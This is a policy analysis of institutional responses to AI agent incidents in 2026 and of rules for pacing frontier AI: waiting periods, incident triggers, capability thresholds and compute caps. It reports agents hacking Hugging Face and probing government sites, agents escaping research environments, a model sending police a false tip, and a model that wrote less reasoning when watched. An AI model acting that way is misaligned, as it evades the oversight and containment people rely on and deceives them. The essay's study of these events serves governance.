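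Definitions are also a problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes the scope of the EU's reporting duty as legally uncertain. Similarly, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, US officials still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident.

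Even perfect records of serious incidents would be too sparse to settle the question during a single slowdown. In the illustrative model, three years pass without an incident 78 per cent of the time if the slowdown is careful and 22 per cent of the time if it isn't, so an incident-free record favours a careful slowdown by only about 3.5 to 1. Near misses would be much more informative. If they were a hundred times as common as serious incidents, we would expect about 25 over the same three years in a careful slowdown and 150 in a careless one. Researchers could tell the two apart within a few months, provided that developers recorded near misses in the same way throughout.

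## How institutions responded to the AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. According to The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, Hugging Face reported the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible. Other developers, including Anthropic, then disclosed similar breaches. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that in October an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

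These incidents did little damage but got a lot of publicity, so 2026 is a fair test of whether visible failures short of disaster lead institutions to adapt. The test isn't over, because by early December less than five months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure.

### The responses by date

| Date in 2026 | Response | Main prompt | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | US executive order inviting developers to show new models to the government early | Capability gains | Voluntary |
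| Before the breach | Illinois law on AI audits | Work already under way | Law |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act introduced in the House | Work already under way | Not passed |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act introduced in the House | Incident | Not passed |
| 27 July | EU postpones duties for high-risk AI | Schedule | Law |
| July and August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | Incidents | Voluntary, ended |
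| 2 August | EU can enforce its rules for general-purpose AI | Schedule | Law |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses again | Incident | Voluntary, ended |
| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | Incidents and lab leaders' warnings | Voluntary |
| 30 September | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms an investigation | Partly incidents | Existing law |
| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers of Congress | Election | – |
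| 16 November | Commerce Department restricts renting of advanced chips abroad | Probably a chip scandal | Binding rule |
| Early December | Two stricter bills appear in Congress | Incidents and election | Not passed |

Anthropic's delay of its next training run isn't in the table, because Amodei said that no safety incident lay behind it.

The new binding rules in the table all came from a schedule, earlier work or a scandal about chips. The measures prompted by the incidents were voluntary, temporary or still before Congress. The FTC's response is a partial exception, since the agency can compel companies to answer its questions.

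### What the incidents prompted

The companies acted first. OpenAI halted development of some models after the Hugging Face disclosure, and Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training for several weeks. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also acted in unexpected ways on federal websites, and hours later it announced another pause. The immediate cause was a research model that had briefly gained internet access. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counts this as OpenAI's second halt in three months.

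Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most expensive and profitable systems to keep the ability to shut them down and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order would face fines of $20 million a day.

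However, the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. Romano's criticism of crisis laws predicts such mismatches, though Congress could easily fix this one before a vote.

Other members of Congress also drew on the incident. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI systems to an existing bill. In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the Hugging Face incident when they announced a bill on standards for controlling agents. House Republicans later proposed a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including AI attacks. According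 to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board, much like the NTSB, could find causes and recommend changes but not regulate.

The White House preferred to get promises from AI companies, and its accord commits six of them to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Indian Express reported that the meeting brought no movement toward new regulation (*US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*). In mid-October, a new federal task force told AI companies to report incidents and started a 120-day clock (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

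The FTC took the first steps in its investigation before OpenAI's July disclosure, though the incidents probably gave it more to investigate. In October it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, and eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws.

### What would have happened anyway

The European Commission could enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models from 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. Six days before enforcement could begin, the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, until December 2027 at the earliest. The breach changed neither date, because the Act had set the first when it was adopted in 2024 and the Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, when technical standards were running late.

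American officials had also begun to act before July. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026), a report from a June conference, describes policymakers already talking of a "regulatory spring". One cause was Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find thousands of weaknesses in widely used software. The executive order of 2 June created a voluntary scheme that let the government see some new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners did. *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (MeriTalk) notes that the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. *"AI-attack väckarklocka" säger Hugging Face-grundaren* (Dagens PS), a Swedish news report, says the Commerce Department had briefly restricted access to Anthropic's models on security grounds weeks before the breach. Officials were therefore responding to what models could do before any agent was publicly known to have attacked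 anyone outside a laboratory.

The FRONTIER Act is the best example of work prepared in advance. A bipartisan House task force reported on AI in 2024, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the bill in June 2026 and introduced it in July. The bill would require audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend work that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, leaders of both parties had responded to the earlier efforts with indifference.

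The June draft's later history is roughly what the preparation view would predict. The draft would have overridden state AI rules for three years, while Trahan's November revision overrides only weaker ones. By December, none of the three leading bills overrode stronger state laws. The structure came from quiet work, and the terms became stricter after the incidents, although the election could also explain that change.

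### A window that met an election

In September, three conditions that Kingdon thought necessary for reform briefly came close to coinciding: the incidents had made the problem visible, several bills were ready, and politicians were under pressure to act. A Senate draft would have given companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). But the House had one working week left before the campaign. Speaker Mike Johnson said the developers could slow down on their own, and Democrats expected to control at least one chamber in January, which gave them a reason to wait. By 16 September, Everett and Gold judged the chance of action before the election essentially gone (2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

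Democrats then won at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). This removed some obstacles to legislation, but a bill normally needs 60 votes to advance in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans even if they all agreed. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

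Voters' aims are harder to determine. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. People worried about electricity bills would have given the same answer in the poll as people worried about losing control of AI.

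Another scandal competed for attention on 29 October, when the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials considered a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to be a Chinese asset. She had worked for a company that faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Within 18 days the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers renting such chips through data centres abroad. No comparable rule on agents followed the Hugging Face incident, perhaps because the department already had the legal power to control chip exports, and because Trump did not see those controls as a brake on American companies.

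### What has become law and what has changed in practice

By 4 December Congress had passed none of the bills on the safety of advanced AI. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas would make it into a final law. The lack of a law is weak evidence against the burst view, because four and a half months is a short time. Congress took ten weeks to reform airport screening after the 2001 attacks, but about eight months to pass the drug law after the elixir deaths. Both disasters killed far more people than any agent incident in 2026.

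The bills themselves have become more demanding. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three leading ones, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

- **FRONTIER Act:** It relies on independent bodies to check developers and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **MONITOR Act:** Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
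- **SAFE AI Act (draft):** Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed it in March 2027, most measures would start in September 2028.

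There is more to show in the companies' practice. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without internet access for its most advanced models. It had first set teams of agents to escape from its own research environments, and they succeeded by finding software flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI says in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that it fixed the flaws and found no easy route by which agents could reach the internet while hiding this from its monitors. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the company also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. (NDTV dates the model's escape to 2 September, but an 11-day pause that ended on 1 October points to 20 September.)

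This may count as adaptation if it lasts. The July pause did not prevent the September escape, and the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research were still finding new weaknesses in October. The ban on internet access is OpenAI's own rule and was about two months old in early December. A competitor's progress could tempt the company to relax it. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again.

The White House accord will soon provide an easier test because it now has dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. By 31 January the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they aim for an independent committee of each board to meet. Nobody can fine a company that misses a date. Meeting the dates would show only that the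 auditors exist. Outsiders would still need to know whether an auditor had ever made a company change something.

### Other explanations

The incidents may not have caused all these responses. Capability gains, public warnings by lab leaders and the campaign came around the same time, and each could have led to some of them.

The order of events gives a little evidence about what prompted Congress to act. Between OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July and Amodei's essay on 12 September, members introduced or announced the Kill Switch, FRONTIER and agent-control bills. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that senators were also reworking an older AI safety bill, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed banning superintelligence. The essay can't have prompted these efforts, but attention from party leaders did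 follow it. An NPR report carried by NEPM links the new urgency in Congress that week to industry leaders' warnings.

Those warnings were also connected to the incidents. Amodei used the Hugging Face attack as evidence, and the Anthropic researcher who resigned that month was speaking to a public that had read about the attack. If the breach influenced the leaders and the leaders influenced Congress, their warnings are not purely a rival explanation. Capability gains are a more serious rival, since more capable models can cause both more incidents and more concern among officials who have seen no incident.

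Incidents also came to light partly because people were looking for them. OpenAI began a broad review of its models' activity after the Hugging Face incident, and some of the summer's failures became public only afterwards. The rise in disclosures is therefore partly a response to that first incident, and may be weak evidence of how often agents misbehave.

### Whether anyone will read an incident as a warning

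Some AI safety advocates doubt that incidents alone can persuade people. They argue that seeing an incident as a "warning shot" requires interpretation. An early failure does little harm, almost by definition, so a sceptic can treat it as a bug that has since been fixed. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, many people found it funny. Near misses are similarly ambiguous.

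Two people can agree about what happened in an incident, reason correctly, and still differ on whether it should change their views. Suppose both think there is a 20 per cent chance that advanced agents will be very hard to control. The first believes an escape like the one in July is ten times as likely if that is true than if it is false, and so should now put the chance at about 71 per cent. The second thinks careless testing would produce such an escape either way, and so should stay at 20 per cent.

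In 2026, OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, and Bengio called it a wake-up call. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI in Sweden, thinks deceptive behaviour in a test is evidence about the developer's precautions, not evidence that the software has a will of its own. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" for similar reasons. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly and that commentators repeated the industry's story about the agents' power. Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a hoax.

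OpenAI ran escape tests before it resumed training, and agents still found ways out. This somewhat favours Bengio's reading, because if poor precautions were the whole explanation, the escapes should have stopped once OpenAI tried hard to contain the agents. But a company can try hard for a few weeks and still be bad at security, so Dignum's reading remains possible.

Reform may not depend on who is right. Dignum's reading leads to testing obligations, duties to report incidents and liability for foreseeable harm, and the bills already include much of this. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also rejects treating AI tools as if they were people and has suggested that companies should answer for the harm their products do. A government that blames the company may act sooner than one that first has to be convinced about superintelligence.

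Other advocates reply that attention rose through 2026 without a catastrophe. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. A single poll can't show a trend, but a few Republicans have joined proposals to slow development, and candidates campaigned on AI. These advocates add that uncontrolled AI, unlike most disasters, would threaten the politicians who ignored the warnings. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, which they say governments took seriously before anyone had used one. Governments did take the bomb seriously enough to build it, but the main American and Soviet proposals for international control came in 1946, after Hiroshima.

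People who changed their minds would be better evidence that the incidents had an effect. Bengio had warned about AI for years, so his alarm in July is weak evidence. Moran, Lawler and Representative Celeste Maloy are Republicans who now back binding rules, against the usual preference of their party's leaders. The positions of the president and the speaker mattered most to what could become law, and they had barely changed by December.

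Some advocates think the public's response to an incident depends more on the victim than on the explanation. In their view, most people see an attack on Hugging Face as a problem for Hugging Face, but would demand action if an agent closed an airport. This idea was partly tested in September, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed government websites. The evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried to hack into the Department of Education's site, though the department found no sign of any effect. Most members of Congress had already gone home to campaign, but Congress had still passed no law on agents by early December. So far, an incident involving a government target has not been enough to produce a law without harm that people can feel.

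The cause of serious harm might also be unclear at first. If an AI system that manages equipment caused deaths in several hospitals, each hospital would probably look first for a local cause, such as a power cut, and many people might accept that explanation before investigators found the common cause. The July breach was easier to trace because OpenAI identified its own models within five days. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, says the company at first had no idea where the attack was coming from.

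Advocates on both sides therefore give much the same advice, which is to explain the risk and write the proposals before the next incident. They differ on how much effort to save for when an incident draws attention and how much to spend persuading people one at a time. The details need settling early because even victims may not support the first remedy offered. The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* reports that the chief executive of Hugging Face, the company attacked, wanted mandatory public reporting of agent attacks but would not endorse the kill-switch bill, which was the first remedy proposed.

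Phil Aroneanu, who runs a new campaign to halt the development of frontier AI, believes a pause would give Congress enough time to write good legislation. Some members of Congress are trying to prepare without a pause. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system fails, the caucus intends to use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find the cause quickly and advise Congress on how to respond.

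## Calendar rules, incident triggers and capability thresholds for pacing AI

Any rule for slowing AI must specify when developers have to slow down and when they may speed up again. The proposals and voluntary measures of 2026 use four kinds of rule, including the *rate limit*, a standing cap on something developers need for progress, such as computing power.

| Kind of rule | What starts the slowdown | What ends it | Example from 2026 |
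|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar rule | A date, or a new model | Time passing | Amodei's 60 to 90 day waiting period |
| Capability threshold | A model reaching a set ability | Proof of matching safeguards | OpenAI's proposal of 30 November |
| Rate limit | The rule taking effect | Someone loosening it | A cap on computing power for AI research |
| Incident trigger | A defined kind of incident | A fixed time, or a repair | OpenAI's voluntary pause in September |

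In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had advanced much faster since the summer, mainly by helping to build its successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. He also feared, after the Hugging Face attack, that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He wanted companies to admit outside evaluators, democracies to agree on limits, and governments to seek coordination with authoritarian states.

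*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law with five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new model, let government agencies or licensed bodies test it, and give evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The other two parts, a waiting period and capability thresholds, would slow development. Amodei still opposes a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

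### Waiting for a fixed time

In March 2023 an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer did. The letter asked developers to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, so Amodei's complaint that nobody had a good use for the time is a little unfair. But the six-month minimum did not depend on whether the protocols were finished.

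Amodei's waiting period is narrower. A company could finish and sell a much more capable model, but for 60 to 90 days it could not use the model to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The AI Futures Project, which suggested a nine-month version in August, notes that the public would then probably get new models before companies used them for their own AI research. Outsiders would gain some experience with each model before its developer used it to build the next.

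A wait costs a company less time than its length suggests, because research continues with the older model. If the new model would make research s times as fast, a wait of L days sets the company back by roughly:

delay = L × (1 − 1/s)

A 75-day wait sets a company back 15 days if the new model speeds up research by a quarter, and about 37 days if it doubles the speed. The company loses time with each new model, so the delays add up. A waiting period therefore slows development most when AI is improving itself quickly. People who doubt that this will happen should expect very little delay, so they have little reason to oppose a waiting period.

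Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has estimated the delays from Amodei's measures, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). His colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimated the effect of a rate limit:

| Measure | Estimated delay | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work | Applies throughout the rapid phase of self-improvement |
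| 60 to 90 day wait | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months, to the same two points | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement |
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | Other research continues |
| 15 per cent cap on computing power for improving capabilities | About a year until the intelligence explosion | Starts in January 2027 |

Lifland's figures are medians of very wide ranges, and he calls the assumption behind the 60-to-90-day estimate generous. Amodei would apply the wait only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

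The six-week delay received the most attention but delays AI the least. It postponed only *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Researchers could continue their other experiments, and the January run can use whatever they discover in the meantime. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect of this delay. The 14-day wait is shorter, but it would delay AI more if Anthropic kept to it for years.

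The weakness of any fixed period is that nobody knows beforehand when the time will be most valuable. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a pause that comes too early wastes time on studying models that researchers can learn little from, and delays evidence about when the dangerous period will begin. It recommends restrictions that regulators can tighten or loosen as they learn.

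A fixed pause may also be followed by a burst of rapid development. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, this happens only if the restriction ends suddenly and developers can then catch up with where they would have been without it. Both conditions could easily have held for the pause proposed in 2023. A waiting period carries less of this risk because companies continue to train models during it, though staff could save up research tasks for the day it ends.

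### What Anthropic did with a quiet delay

Anthropic's delay is a small test of what a company does with extra time when nothing has gone wrong. The company said it wanted to improve the alignment of its next model and the security of its *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Amodei said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. According to The Straits Times, he said the extra time had let the company assign more people to security work and fix more than 18,000 issues it found in its own systems.

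This is evidence for steady learning, at least inside a company. No disaster forced the work, and Anthropic defined success as better security rather than a published report. But the number of issues doesn't show how serious they were. Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in a prospectus filed on 26 October, five weeks before the essay. If staff fixed all 18,000 issues in those five weeks, they closed about 500 a day, so most were probably minor or software did much of the fixing.

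The quiet weeks also came after an alarming summer. In September Amodei had urged every developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, and Anthropic had disclosed breaches by its own models. The company may have used a quiet autumn well because of that summer, and we can't tell from this case what it would have done after a quiet one.

Outsiders can't easily check the delay. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that staff would probably expose a fake pause. Tech Trenches accepts that the company moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic set both dates and will decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough. It also kept releasing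 products, including two new models in November.

The delay doesn't show that anyone outside the company adapted. Better protected weights reduce the risk to everyone else, but a regulator or hospital could not plan to use time it didn't know about. The delay will also end in January, just as the new Congress begins work. By Lifland's estimate, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, so even well-informed outsiders would have almost no extra time to prepare.

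Outsiders did learn something about Anthropic that autumn, because the company had agreed to let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Because METR needed access more than time, it could have learned this without a delay in training.

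### Proving safeguards before going further

The other slowing measure in Amodei's law would block companies from training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. The delay would therefore apply only to dangerous models and last until their safeguards were ready.

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a similar proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want laboratories to limit how far superintelligence exceeds human abilities, because people could lose control even of a system that shared their values. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the limit would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before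 crossing each threshold. Amodei wants governments to enforce his thresholds by law, while OpenAI's proposal relies on agreement among laboratories. OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. One gives the model a test passage and records the probability pᵢ that it assigned to each word or word fragment that actually came next. For N fragments:

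L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = eᴸ

Lower values of L mean better prediction. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that L was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks new capabilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, that range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

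Pachocki's range is an extrapolation, not a limit he proposed. Perplexity also has serious weaknesses as a measure, some of which he acknowledges. Laboratories use different data, so their scores aren't comparable. Training after pretraining can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining score, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became more dangerous. Pachocki recommends combining several measures.

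Even with a good measure of capability, someone has to judge whether the safeguards are adequate. Lifland thinks the present science of risk assessment makes contested judgements unavoidable, but he would still give governments the power to block models. Few assessors exist to make these judgements. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed an earlier OpenAI framework and found that the company had specified thresholds, measurement and assessors in far less detail than how federal rules would override state laws.

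Developers' own tests are also becoming harder to interpret. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model recognized about half the time that safety testers were testing it, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A strict threshold rule would have required the company to wait for a better test.

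The AI Futures Project suggested in August that governments could limit the risk of an irreversible AI takeover. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing one, and the company would have to stay below, for example, 1 per cent a month. By comparison, American aviation rules allow one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If three companies each ran a 1 per cent risk every month, the chance that at least one would cause a takeover within 18 months would be about 42 per cent. If safety work stretched development to 30 months and the monthly risk stayed the same, the chance would be about 60 per cent. The monthly limit therefore has to fall as development slows to keep the total risk from rising.

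Voluntary thresholds are weakest when competition is close. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In 2025 OpenAI had written in its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. One company's restraint achieves less if another releases the same capability, so these exceptions are understandable, but any company could use them in a tight race.

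A legal duty would remove that excuse, but companies would still be tempted to tell regulators what they want to hear. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, worries in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies could easily game mandatory risk reports. He notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's law alongside its own scaling policy, and takes this as a sign that a company will write one document for the law and another to actually use.

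### Capping computing power

A rate limit avoids many of these judgements. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power to make its models more capable, and a cap of 15 per cent would move most of that to customers and safety research. The company would log and classify every job on its chips and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would check them.

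Larsen and Dean think the resulting year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use it to set up a more durable regime, such as an international agreement. Their proposal therefore depends heavily on institutions using the time well, and a burst theorist would doubt that they will. Unlike a simple pause, though, it would leave companies and auditors with a tested disclosure system that a later law could adopt.

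A constant cap adds most of its time while AI capabilities are still fairly low, as it also did in Gan's model. The AI Futures Project would rather have the time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can help more with safety research. In August it described well-run risk limits as ideal for that reason. But these limits need more preparation than a cap, and by December Lifland was arguing that compute caps were more promising.

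The size of the effect depends on how AI improves. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of task that AI can complete, and finds that halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of task length. If that length now doubles every four months, a year of slower growth would make it about three times as long instead of eight. But the model assumes that AI cannot improve its own software without more computing power, and many supporters of pacing worry most that it could.

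Companies could also cheat by hiding chips or describing capabilities research as safety research. In a supplement to the proposal, Dean and Larsen concede that their basic auditing method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown under pressure. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all computing power, a company that reported using 15 per cent could be using 21 per cent.

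*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) argues that caps are about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better, and that using both would be ideal. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has a larger effect once AI does more of the research.

Unless China also slows down, any delay these rules cause has to be shorter than the American lead. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. A 60 to 90 day wait would fit within either lead. A year's delay would fit only within the larger one, although slower American progress would also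 give Chinese developers less to copy.

### Stopping after an incident

OpenAI's 11-day pause in September shows how an incident can start a slowdown. The company chose when to stop and when to resume. A law would have to define what counts as an incident, how long the halt lasts and who could end it.

Anthropic published a policy framework in June that contains some parts of an incident trigger. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that developers would have to report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days, and that the government could block risky models. A full incident trigger would also include a fixed response, such as a 30-day halt.

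The reporting deadline would matter a lot. If an agent escaped on the first day of a 14-day waiting period, the company could wait until the fifteenth day to report the escape. By then, the company might already be using the model to build the next one.

A halt also punishes whoever reports the problem. Pilots report their mistakes partly because doing so protects them, but an AI company that reported an escape would lose a month of research, so it might define incidents narrowly or discourage staff from looking for them. Exempting failures that developers find in planned tests would protect useful experiments, such as OpenAI's attempts to break out of its own research environments. But the Hugging Face attack also began in a planned test, so the exemption would have to end as soon as an agent reached an outside system.

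The cause of an incident may still be in dispute while the time limit runs. A developer could blame a customer's settings or a contractor's mistake, and a regulator might need months to find out who was responsible. It would be safer to stop work first and investigate afterwards, though developers would then sometimes have to stop because of other people's errors.

The most serious objection to an incident trigger is that it does nothing until something goes wrong. If a model hides its dangerous behaviour, or its first serious failure is a catastrophe, the halt comes too late. A trigger makes more sense as an addition to another rule than as the only rule.

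### One invented year under each rule

Suppose a company has the following year:

- **1 January:** It finishes Model A, which speeds up its research by a tenth.
- **1 April:** One of Model A's agents leaves its test environment. Monitoring software stops it within an hour, before it reaches anyone outside.
- **1 July:** The company finishes Model B, which doubles the speed of its research and passes a capability threshold.
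- **1 November:** The safeguards for Model B are ready, and a government agency has rehearsed its response to a failure.

The calendar rule keeps each new model out of AI research for 75 days. The incident trigger withdraws the latest model from research for 30 days after an escape, even a harmless one. The capability threshold keeps Model B out of research until its safeguards are ready.

The hybrid rule combines all three. Every new model waits at least 60 days, and can then enter research use only when there is evidence that both the company and the agency are prepared. After an escape, the company withdraws its latest model for 30 days, and the minimum wait for its next model rises by 30 days.

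| Rule | Days Model A is out of research | Days Model B is out of research |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar rule | 75 | 75 |
| Incident trigger | 30 | 0 |
| Capability threshold | 0 | 123 |
| Hybrid | 90 | 123 |

Under the calendar rule, Model B starts helping with research on 14 September, 48 days before its safeguards are ready. The incident trigger causes a halt in April but does nothing about the much more important change in July. The threshold works best here because it doesn't delay the harmless model and holds back the dangerous one for as long as necessary.

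However, the threshold works well because everyone in the example judges Model B correctly. Suppose instead that an assessor wrongly clears it after 31 days, or that the company conceals the near miss in April, or both. The table gives the number of days Model B stays out of research:

| Rule | No mistakes | Near miss concealed | Model B wrongly cleared | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar rule | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
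| Incident trigger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Capability threshold | 123 | 123 | 31 | 31 |
| Hybrid | 123 | 123 | 90 | 60 |

The hybrid's minimum wait limits the damage from a bad assessment, and its extension limits the damage further if the company reports the near miss. The calendar rule does better than the hybrid only when the assessment is bad and the company doesn't report the near miss, because the calendar rule's fixed wait is longer.

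The hybrid's extra caution with Model A causes a fairly small delay. By the earlier formula, 90 days without a model that speeds up research by a tenth sets the company back about eight days. The 123 days without Model B set it back about 62 days.

A rate limit works differently because it delays Model B's arrival. If the limit cut the speed of capabilities research to 60 per cent, work that would have finished on 1 July would finish on 1 November. Safety staff who needed four months to study Model B itself would not finish until March, and the limit alone would not stop the company from using the model in the meantime. A rate limit would therefore work better alongside the hybrid than in place of it.

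### Making the hybrid work

The exit condition matters most for adaptation outside the company. If the rule requires only evidence of the developer's own safety work, a regulator can do nothing for the whole wait. The rule could also require evaluators to finish their tests, the agency to rehearse its response to an escape, and the operators of important systems to receive warnings about new abilities such as hacking. Officials can finish these small tasks in a few months, unlike a new law.

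Requiring outsiders to prepare could let a slow agency block a model by failing to do its job, and a developer's opponents might prefer that. One remedy is a deadline, perhaps 180 days after the company finishes the model, by which a named official must either approve its use in research or publish reasons for further delay. Officials would then have to act without a disaster to prompt them, and courts or Congress could question an unjustified delay.

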